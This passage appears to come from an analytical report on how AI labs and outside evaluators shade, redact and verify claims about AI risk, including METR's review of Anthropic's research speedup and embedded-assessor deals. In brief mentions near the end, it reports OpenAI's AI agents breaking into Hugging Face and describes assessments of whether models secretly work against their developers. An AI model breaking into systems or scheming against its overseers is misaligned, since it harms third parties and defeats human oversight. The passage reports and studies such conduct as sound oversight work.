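| Overall judgement, including non-public evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

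The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects how uncertain the benchmark evidence is.

The 1.4 is also hard to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so get higher index scores than an independent evaluator would find.

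METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI.

In informal Slack emoji polls, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Enthusiastic users tend to be poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and an employee who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for each one to finish.

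### Why the two findings can both be right

METR's central estimates are consistent with the Opus 5.5 card. If Anthropic was moving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). With METR's rounder figure of 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total acceleration would have to be 2.25 times, which is within METR's range but above its best guess.

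The choice of baseline could reverse this conclusion. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. METR compared it with an earlier period when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. If that help had made research 10% faster, AI's total speedup would be about 1.9 times, and if it had made research 20% faster, just over two times. Nobody outside Anthropic can check which figure is closer, and even METR's figure of 80% is a guess.

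The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR counted. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. The last model probably came too late for the Opus 5.5 card, and Brinsa notes that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a speedup of 1.7 times in its card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, and that METR got a higher number because it included new unreleased models.

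So an honest lab could have published the September finding and still agreed with METR in November. To show that Anthropic shaded the finding, a critic would need to know Anthropic's best estimate in September and how Anthropic defined each part of "sustained doubling attributable to AI" before it saw the data.

METR's figure could also be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may be where AI has improved most, or because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low if METR has given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen further, or to evidence that the index sometimes understates growth in real-world impact.

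Ajeya Cotra's own reading of Anthropic's rules and METR's assessment was less favourable to Anthropic than this arithmetic. Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety thresholds.

### What Anthropic redacted

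METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which held a redaction right, meaning a contractual power to remove information from the published version. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. (For a separate review in October, Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that it redacted nothing.)

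Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

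His argument is plausible, since a description of what makes one lab faster would presumably help the others. But the same redactions protect Anthropic from criticism of its threshold decisions, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. Thezvi reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence. METR itself is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

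McCandlish didn't dispute METR's findings. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to measure. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was preparing to go public that month, so it may have welcomed evidence of rapid progress, which could impress investors but also bring the company closer to a threshold in that policy.

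Two other details affect how much trust the assessment deserves. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

### Two versions of the August report

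The stronger evidence of shading comes from the August Risk Report, because METR read both the public and private versions, which Brinsa quotes. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

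METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

Outsiders rarely see a lab's own best estimate this clearly. The estimate was only 0.03 below the threshold of 2, so a reader who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean about 1.5 times the old speed would have guessed too low by almost 0.5, an error in the reassuring direction. A difference of 0.03 is also meaningless when the estimates are uncertain by several tenths, so "less than two" made the result sound more settled than it was.

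Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The public wording agreed with its private central estimate, and Anthropic told the public that its confidence had fallen. It may also have simplified a complicated passage without thinking much about how readers would take it. The gap between the two versions is well documented, but nobody has shown that it was deliberate. If it was, the shading was mild and downward. Anthropic had not shaded its claims on the same question in June, when it published the eightfold figure with a prominent warning.

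### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some labs have made their safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. It argued that a halt by one company would change who leads but achieve nothing broader.

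OpenAI included a related clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safety thresholds. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

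The argument for such clauses is strongest when a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little harm while inconveniencing honest users. A careful lab that pauses may also lose the lead to a careless one, along with its influence over how the industry develops. If a lab would abandon a promise under pressure, the promise isn't worth much, so it may be more honest to state the exception in advance.

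The main objection to these clauses is that they make rivals' claims part of the safety standard. Suppose Lab A will pause only if it leads by at least five points on some index. Its model really scores 60 and Lab B's scores 54, so A should pause. But B publishes its best run, 57, and A appears to lead by only three points. B's shaded capability score has removed A's duty to pause, although A's model is no safer.

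A lab that boasts that its model is dangerous can have a similar effect. If lab B announces that its model is dangerously capable and then releases it with weak safeguards, lab A has an argument for relaxing its own. If B instead under-elicits its model's capabilities and reports a low risk, A has to decide whether the model is high-risk without access to B's evidence. OpenAI's promise to confirm that the risks have changed reduces this problem, but OpenAI would still be judging a case in which it has a commercial interest.

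Anthropic's insistence on verification has a similar weakness. It makes sense to ask for proof that rivals have paused, since a rival could gain by pretending. But if a lab demands that proof while accepting rivals' published scores as evidence that they are close behind, unreliable claims will usually give it a reason to carry on. A clause of this kind would work better if an independent party measured the lead and verified the pause.

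### Ranking labs on safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D-. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is much more capable than people.

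The ranking gives labs a reason to compete on safety, and the low grades make it hard for the top-ranked lab to boast. But the panel relied mainly on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a lab can raise its grade by publishing a policy or a longer system card. These publications are often useful, but the panel couldn't rerun the tests. The index therefore gives little protection against a lab that makes too little effort to elicit a dangerous capability but describes its procedure well.

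Anthropic's detailed Risk Reports probably help its grade in the index, but they also gave METR something to criticise. A lab that reveals less may get a lower grade but avoid headlines about understated risks. Whether disclosure benefits a lab depends on whether customers and officials notice the grade or the headlines.

### Letting a competitor run the tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and each published its findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on whether they followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed against their users. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could test the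 models themselves.

Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made fewer errors than OpenAI's models, which answered more often, but were less useful. A lab could have made either company's models look better by publishing only the error rate or only the refusal rate.

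Each lab could have gained by making its competitor look unsafe, but it also knew that the competitor was about to publish a similar report on the lab's own models. This may have encouraged fairness or excessive politeness. The most credible findings go against the tester's interest, such as Anthropic's praise of o3 and OpenAI's praise of how Claude handled conflicting instructions. OpenAI also had less to lose by August, because GPT-5 had just replaced the tested models in ChatGPT.

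The results don't amount to a ranking, because each lab used its own tests and knew its own models better. OpenAI warned that these differences made a fair, exact comparison difficult. A tester could easily mistake an unfamiliar model's response to a badly chosen harness for a safety problem, or miss a problem that the model's developer would know how to provoke.

Competitors could be especially useful for detecting under-elicitation, because a lab that hopes to find a dangerous capability in a rival's model has a strong incentive to try hard. The 2025 exercise made little use of this advantage, because it mostly tested how models behave rather than whether they had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. If it were extended to thresholds, the competitor would also gain from exaggerating what it found.

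## What do evaluators gain or lose by publishing an unwelcome result?

An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result can gain credibility and attention, but it risks losing access, money or future work from the lab it criticises. That risk depends on who pays the evaluator and what the lab can withhold.

### What evaluators need from labs

Anyone can test a released model by paying for it like an ordinary customer. A lab therefore can't easily stop an outsider from publishing a disappointing score, as Epoch AI did for the released version of o3. But an outsider can't test an unreleased model, read a lab's monitoring records or interview its staff unless the lab agrees. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe two usual arrangements. Either a lab volunteers for an evaluation, or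 it commissions and pays for one, and in both cases the lab controls the terms. They also cite reports of labs limiting evaluators' access to details of their models and setting very short deadlines. (They work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they would gain from rules that strengthen independent evaluators.)

Four types of evaluator depend on labs in different ways:

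| Type | Example | Who pays | What a lab can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | METR | Donors | Unreleased models, internal data, free use of models |
| Commercial leaderboard | Arena | Investors and customers, including AI developers | Unreleased models, paid work |
| Contractor | Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | The lab | The contract and all internal access |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Unreleased models and internal data, unless a law requires access |

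A contractor has the most to lose, because the lab can end both its income and its access with one decision. A government institute keeps its budget even if it annoys a lab, although ministers who want the lab to invest in their country may want to avoid a quarrel.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the labs it evaluates. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but that labs give it access and tokens, the units of text developers use to price their models. METR also uses the tokens for research and engineering, so it would have to replace them if a lab cut it off.

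A lab can influence an evaluator without threatening it, because the evaluator can work out for itself what a harsh report would cost. Suppose access to a lab is worth $3 million to an evaluator over the next few years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it from 5% to 15%. The report would then cost the evaluator $300,000 on average.

Evaluators also have reasons to publish bad news, which shows their independence and attracts far more coverage than good news. A non-profit whose donors worry about AI catastrophes may raise money more easily after an alarming report than after a reassuring one. Evaluators could therefore shade their claims in either direction. There is no evidence that METR exaggerates to please donors, and METR has also published reassuring conclusions, as in its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

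Even honest evaluators can produce lenient reports if the lab chooses among them. Suppose five evaluators would each rate a model's risk on a 100-point scale, and their honest ratings differ with a standard deviation of ten points. If the lab correctly guesses from past work which evaluator will be most lenient and hires them, the published rating will on average be about 12 points lower than a typical evaluator's. The arithmetic is the same as for picking the best of five variants.

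### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories there. The researchers left about half under the existing system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

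Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the independent engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false readings came mainly from bad incentives rather than incompetence.

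Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their main comparison can't separate the effect of central payment from that of repeated measurements. An evaluator that takes no money from a lab has adopted only part of the package that worked in Gujarat, because the lab still chooses the evaluator and often nobody repeats the evaluator's work.

### Competition among credit-rating agencies

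Credit ratings give some reason to doubt that competition between evaluators would be another remedy, even though readers could ignore the evaluators that go easy on labs. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agencies that rate them, and it can take some of its business elsewhere.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the two dominant American credit rating agencies, Standard & Poor's and Moody's, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, while a third agency, Fitch, was growing. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and the older agencies gave higher ratings in the industries where they faced more competition. When Fitch's market share was one standard deviation higher, their ratings were roughly a tenth to half of a step higher, where a step is the difference between, for example, A and A+. The ratings also became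 less informative. They were less closely matched to the interest rates that investors demanded, and they predicted defaults less well.

This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because Fitch's market share did not vary at random. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) argued that other differences between industries explain the pattern. They found no effect of competition after controlling for these differences.

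Stock analysts seem to do the opposite, since they were less biased where more of them competed. Both findings can hold if the effect of competition depends on whose favour the evaluators compete for. Analysts who compete for investors' attention have a reason to be accurate because investors want accurate forecasts, whereas agencies that compete for bond issuers' fees have a reason to be generous because issuers want high ratings. By this reasoning, more AI evaluators would help readers if they competed for readers, donors or public funds, but could make matters worse if they competed for contracts from labs.

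### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat remedy would be hard to copy exactly. The auditors there measured smoke with standard equipment, and another engineer could check a reading within weeks. A judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer has no comparable check. Random assignment also needs a large pool of interchangeable evaluators, and only a few organisations can currently assess the most advanced models. Most importantly, Gujarat's factories had to accept an audit. (Some American states have begun to require audits of AI developers or to license evaluators.)

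Separate payment would be easier to arrange, since labs could contribute to a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues discuss such arrangements. A second team could also rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests, at least where the result is a score rather than a judgement.

A weaker remedy is to ban fees that depend on the result. Dave and colleagues mention that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover such fees, access to models, and recusal for conflicts of interest. A ban would remove the crudest incentive, but evaluators would still hope for another contract. In Gujarat, an auditor could expect to lose a customer after an honest reading even if the fee was fixed.

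### Who paid for FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it didn't say that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch acknowledged the funding in its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3 and its FrontierMath score of about 25%. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, later said that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of that launch. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

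OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on them, and it was preparing a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But readers in December couldn't take any of this into account, because they learned about the funding at about the same time as the score.

The secrecy about OpenAI's funding benefited OpenAI, but much of the criticism fell on Epoch, whose work depends on people trusting it. The funding didn't stop Epoch from embarrassing OpenAI in April 2025 by publishing a FrontierMath score of about 10% for the released o3. The earlier criticism may even have encouraged Epoch to publish, because another suspicion of favouritism would have further damaged its reputation.

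### Leaderboards that sell to the labs they rank

Arena began as a university research project and became a company in 2025. It raised $100 million that May in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Arena sells evaluation services to AI developers, so it ranks its own customers' models. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in several companies whose models Arena ranks, including xAI and Mistral.

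These ties matter less for an individual score than they would for an opinion, because Arena would have to falsify votes to hide a customer's poor result. Arena has more discretion over its rules, such as how many private variants a developer may test and which models appear most often. A commercial leaderboard can make rules that all its customers like, even if those rules make the ranking less useful to readers. This could explain why Arena never adopted the proposal to publish every private variant's score, but Arena also argues that private testing helps developers choose better models, and an outsider can't tell which reason explains it.

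Benchmark makers can have similar ties. Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025 for about $14 billion. Meta therefore owns nearly half of the company that runs a leaderboard ranking Meta's competitors. SWE-bench Pro's public tasks offer some protection because anyone can run them and compare the results with Scale's.

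### Simulating a market for evaluations

The effect of such ties is hard to study directly because nobody can observe the same market with and without them. Dave and colleagues built a simulation that could help, with six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Simple rules determine every decision in some runs, while in others language models play the organisations and decide each month how to spend their budgets. There are too few language-model runs for reliable statistics, so Dave and colleagues use them mainly to read the simulated organisations' reasoning and check whether the results point in the same direction as those from the rule-based runs.

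They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so runs in which a developer captures the evaluator (gains influence over its decisions) can suggest what to look for in real markets but can't show how common capture is.

The basic model also has a feature that makes it an awkward tool for studying unwelcome results. The published score in each round is

$$\hat{s}_t = \max(\hat{s}_{t-1}, \tilde{s}_t)$$

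where $\tilde{s}_t$ is the latest noisy measurement and $\hat{s}_{t-1}$ is the previous published score. If a later measurement is lower, consumers never see it. Suppose a developer's model never improved, and an honest evaluator measured it with fresh noise in each of the simulation's 40 rounds. The final published score would be about 2.2 standard errors too high on average. Dave and colleagues chose this rule to imitate how organisations report scores in public, and it shows that a habit of publishing only improvements would inflate scores without any capture at all.

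### Has METR paid a price for criticism?

METR has published several findings that labs probably disliked, so its experience is a small test of whether labs retaliate. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, then released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. It expected Anthropic to make similar revisions to the public version of Anthropic's own report. A few months later, Anthropic gave METR internal data for an assessment of Anthropic's research speed, and then offered METR broader access than any other evaluator.

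OpenAI has also continued to work with METR after an embarrassing report. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, and OpenAI chose METR again in November. OpenAI at first allowed the investigators only two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and later extended this to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. So a short visit can weaken a report even if the lab removes nothing from it.

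METR seems to have suffered no visible harm from publishing unwelcome results. But it may be a misleading example, because it is the best-known evaluator of its kind and a lab that dropped it would face awkward questions. A less famous organisation could lose its access without anyone noticing. Outsiders also can't count the criticisms that evaluators softened or left out to avoid trouble.

The terms of METR's earlier work gave labs opportunities to influence it. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. Before publishing it, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes and improved a method in response to Anthropic's comments, but kept all their conclusions. Such feedback often improves a report, but an unused veto can still affect a report if the reviewers avoid writing anything that might provoke it.

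METR also made a concession to labs in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies approved what METR disclosed, and METR avoided drawing attention to differences between them. That probably made it easier to get all four to take part, since no company had to fear coming last, but customers and officials learned less about which company was the most careful. METR did say that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

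### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company. The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR published its own proposal, which asked labs to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

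Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed the next day. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak through evaluators who may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter.

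Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can redact only information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The METR team also works separately from METR's other staff, who can't see the team's work even if they work with Anthropic on other projects.

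These terms probably protect METR's conclusions better than its evidence. Anthropic still considers information about training and computing commercially sensitive, so it could again redact much of the kind of information it removed from METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. But the two arranged that assessment before the new programme, so its heavy redactions don't show how Anthropic will apply the new rules.

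Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, with METR on the highest and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, on the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after this review. Caution is reasonable because a careless report on weapons could help someone build one. But Anthropic could meet that concern with a right to redact dangerous details, and requiring approval also lets it block an embarrassing conclusion.

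Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test more easily than Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's work with Accenture as an example of an evaluation that a lab commissions and pays for. Accenture also has a larger business interest in Anthropic's success, since the two companies announced a joint group in December 2025 to sell Claude to large organisations, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. A critical evaluation could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as its relationship with Anthropic.

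Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

### OpenAI's terms of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
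- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

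OpenAI says that assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). For METR's first assessment, the access covers one training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

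Apollo published the most detailed terms. They give it more freedom to publish than SecureBio has at Anthropic, but less access than METR has there:

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing | Can it discuss what the lab removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a Risk Report | Needs approval | No such right announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, with a few exclusions | Narrow redactions, no veto | Yes |
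| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Redactions of confidential information, rules on quoting staff | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system failed for a week, for example, Apollo might establish this from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company block an accurate account when no written record supports it.

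Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls it "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work" and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence, but it might still sell to OpenAI one day and so has a reason to stay on good terms. METR's policy of refusing payment should apply at OpenAI too, while the financial terms for the other three are less clear.

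*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the principles OpenAI set out in September for outside assessments included time to fix problems before an assessor published them. Security researchers commonly give companies this time, because criminals could exploit a flaw that hasn't been repaired. The argument is weaker for a finding that a lab has underestimated a risk, since publishing it wouldn't help an attacker. A delay of a few months could also mean the public learns about a problem only after a newer model has replaced the one tested.

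### Did OpenAI match Anthropic's commitment?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on the day Amodei made it. He said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the November programme falls well short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

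Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This could discourage the employees with the most worrying information, who may not want their managers to know that they are talking to an assessor. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral observer either.)

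OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

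OpenAI's approach has some merit. An assessor with a precise question and the right data may learn more in four months than one with free access to the whole company. OpenAI also appointed four organisations with different skills, while Anthropic gave employee-like access to only one. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

But Altman promised a particular kind of access, and an employee doesn't normally need approval to talk to a colleague. On its published terms, the first phase doesn't meet his commitment, and Mowshowitz concludes the same. OpenAI could still meet it in a later phase. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a September agreement in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but didn't mention Altman's stronger promise, which Mowshowitz finds telling. The programme may well satisfy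 the Accord.

Altman's pledge resembles herding, because he matched a rival's promise within hours, before either company had negotiated the details. A quick promise is easy to make and prevents the rival from looking more responsible. The pledge was shading only if Altman expected, when he made it, to deliver less than readers would infer, and no public evidence shows what he expected. His lawyers and security staff may have raised objections that he hadn't considered. Readers in September had good reason to think the two companies were offering the same thing, but by November the offers differed.

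## Do published claims in fact cluster around rivals' claims?

Published scores for leading AI models often sit close together, but no published study seems to have tested directly whether labs move their claims toward their rivals'. Close scores alone are weak evidence of such herding, because labs with equally good models would publish similar scores even without seeing each other's announcements. To show herding, a researcher would need to find scores that are closer together than they would be if labs reported independently, or claims that change when a rival's claim does. Polling researchers have looked for the first sign in opinion polls for years.

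### Herding among pollsters

A poll of 1,500 randomly chosen people has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points when support is near 50%. Honest pollsters who question different people should therefore get results that differ by about that much. If their published results agree much more closely, some pollsters may have adjusted or withheld an odd result.

Labor lost the 2019 Australian election, although the polls beforehand had all put it at 51% or 52% of the vote between the two main parties, according to Armarium Interreta, a personal blog. If Labor's true support had been 51.5% and ten pollsters had each questioned 1,500 random people, there would have been only about a 0.3% chance of all ten results rounding to 51% or 52%.

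Under the blog's explanation, polls can cluster without any pollster copying a competitor's number. Pollsters have to make many assumptions, such as which main party the supporters of small parties will prefer, and several can be reasonable. A pollster whose first result looks implausible can switch to another set of assumptions. This isn't necessarily shading, because if nine equally good polls show 51% and hers shows 46%, her best estimate of the election result should be about 50.5%. But readers who average the ten published polls will wrongly think they have ten separate measurements.

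Polls can also agree closely without pollsters adjusting their results to match each other's. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) examined American polls for the main professional association of pollsters. The 2024 polls were unusually consistent, especially in swing states, and some observers suspected herding. The task force tested for herding and found no evidence of it. It concluded that the polls probably agreed because more pollsters were using political information, such as how people had voted in 2020, to choose or weight their samples.

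This kind of weighting can shrink the spread a lot. Suppose 95% of each party's voters stay loyal, and a pollster knows exactly how many voters each party has. Weighting a poll of 1,500 people to match those numbers would cut its standard error from 1.3 points to about 0.6. Anyone who still expected a spread of 1.3 points would accuse honest pollsters of herding.

The evidence on whether pollsters herded in Britain's 2015 election is mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the British Polling Council's inquiry found evidence of herding in the final polls, but the inquiry said only that it couldn't rule herding out. Number Cruncher's *Is there evidence of pollsters herding?* found evidence against herding. It compared 55 results, one for each combination of pollster and party, with the average for that party. If the differences came only from random sampling,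 their standard deviation would be one standard error. The actual figure was about 1.8, so the polls varied more than sampling alone would explain. Because the test pooled all the parties, it could still miss herding on the gap between the two largest, which is the headline figure, if pollsters disagreed about small parties.

A shared mistake is even weaker evidence of copying. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also covers eleven exit polls from India's 2024 election. The polls had a common error of 73 seats but differed from one another by only about 22 seats. The pollsters may have copied one another, or they may all have had trouble reaching the same voters.

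### Five labs at 75%

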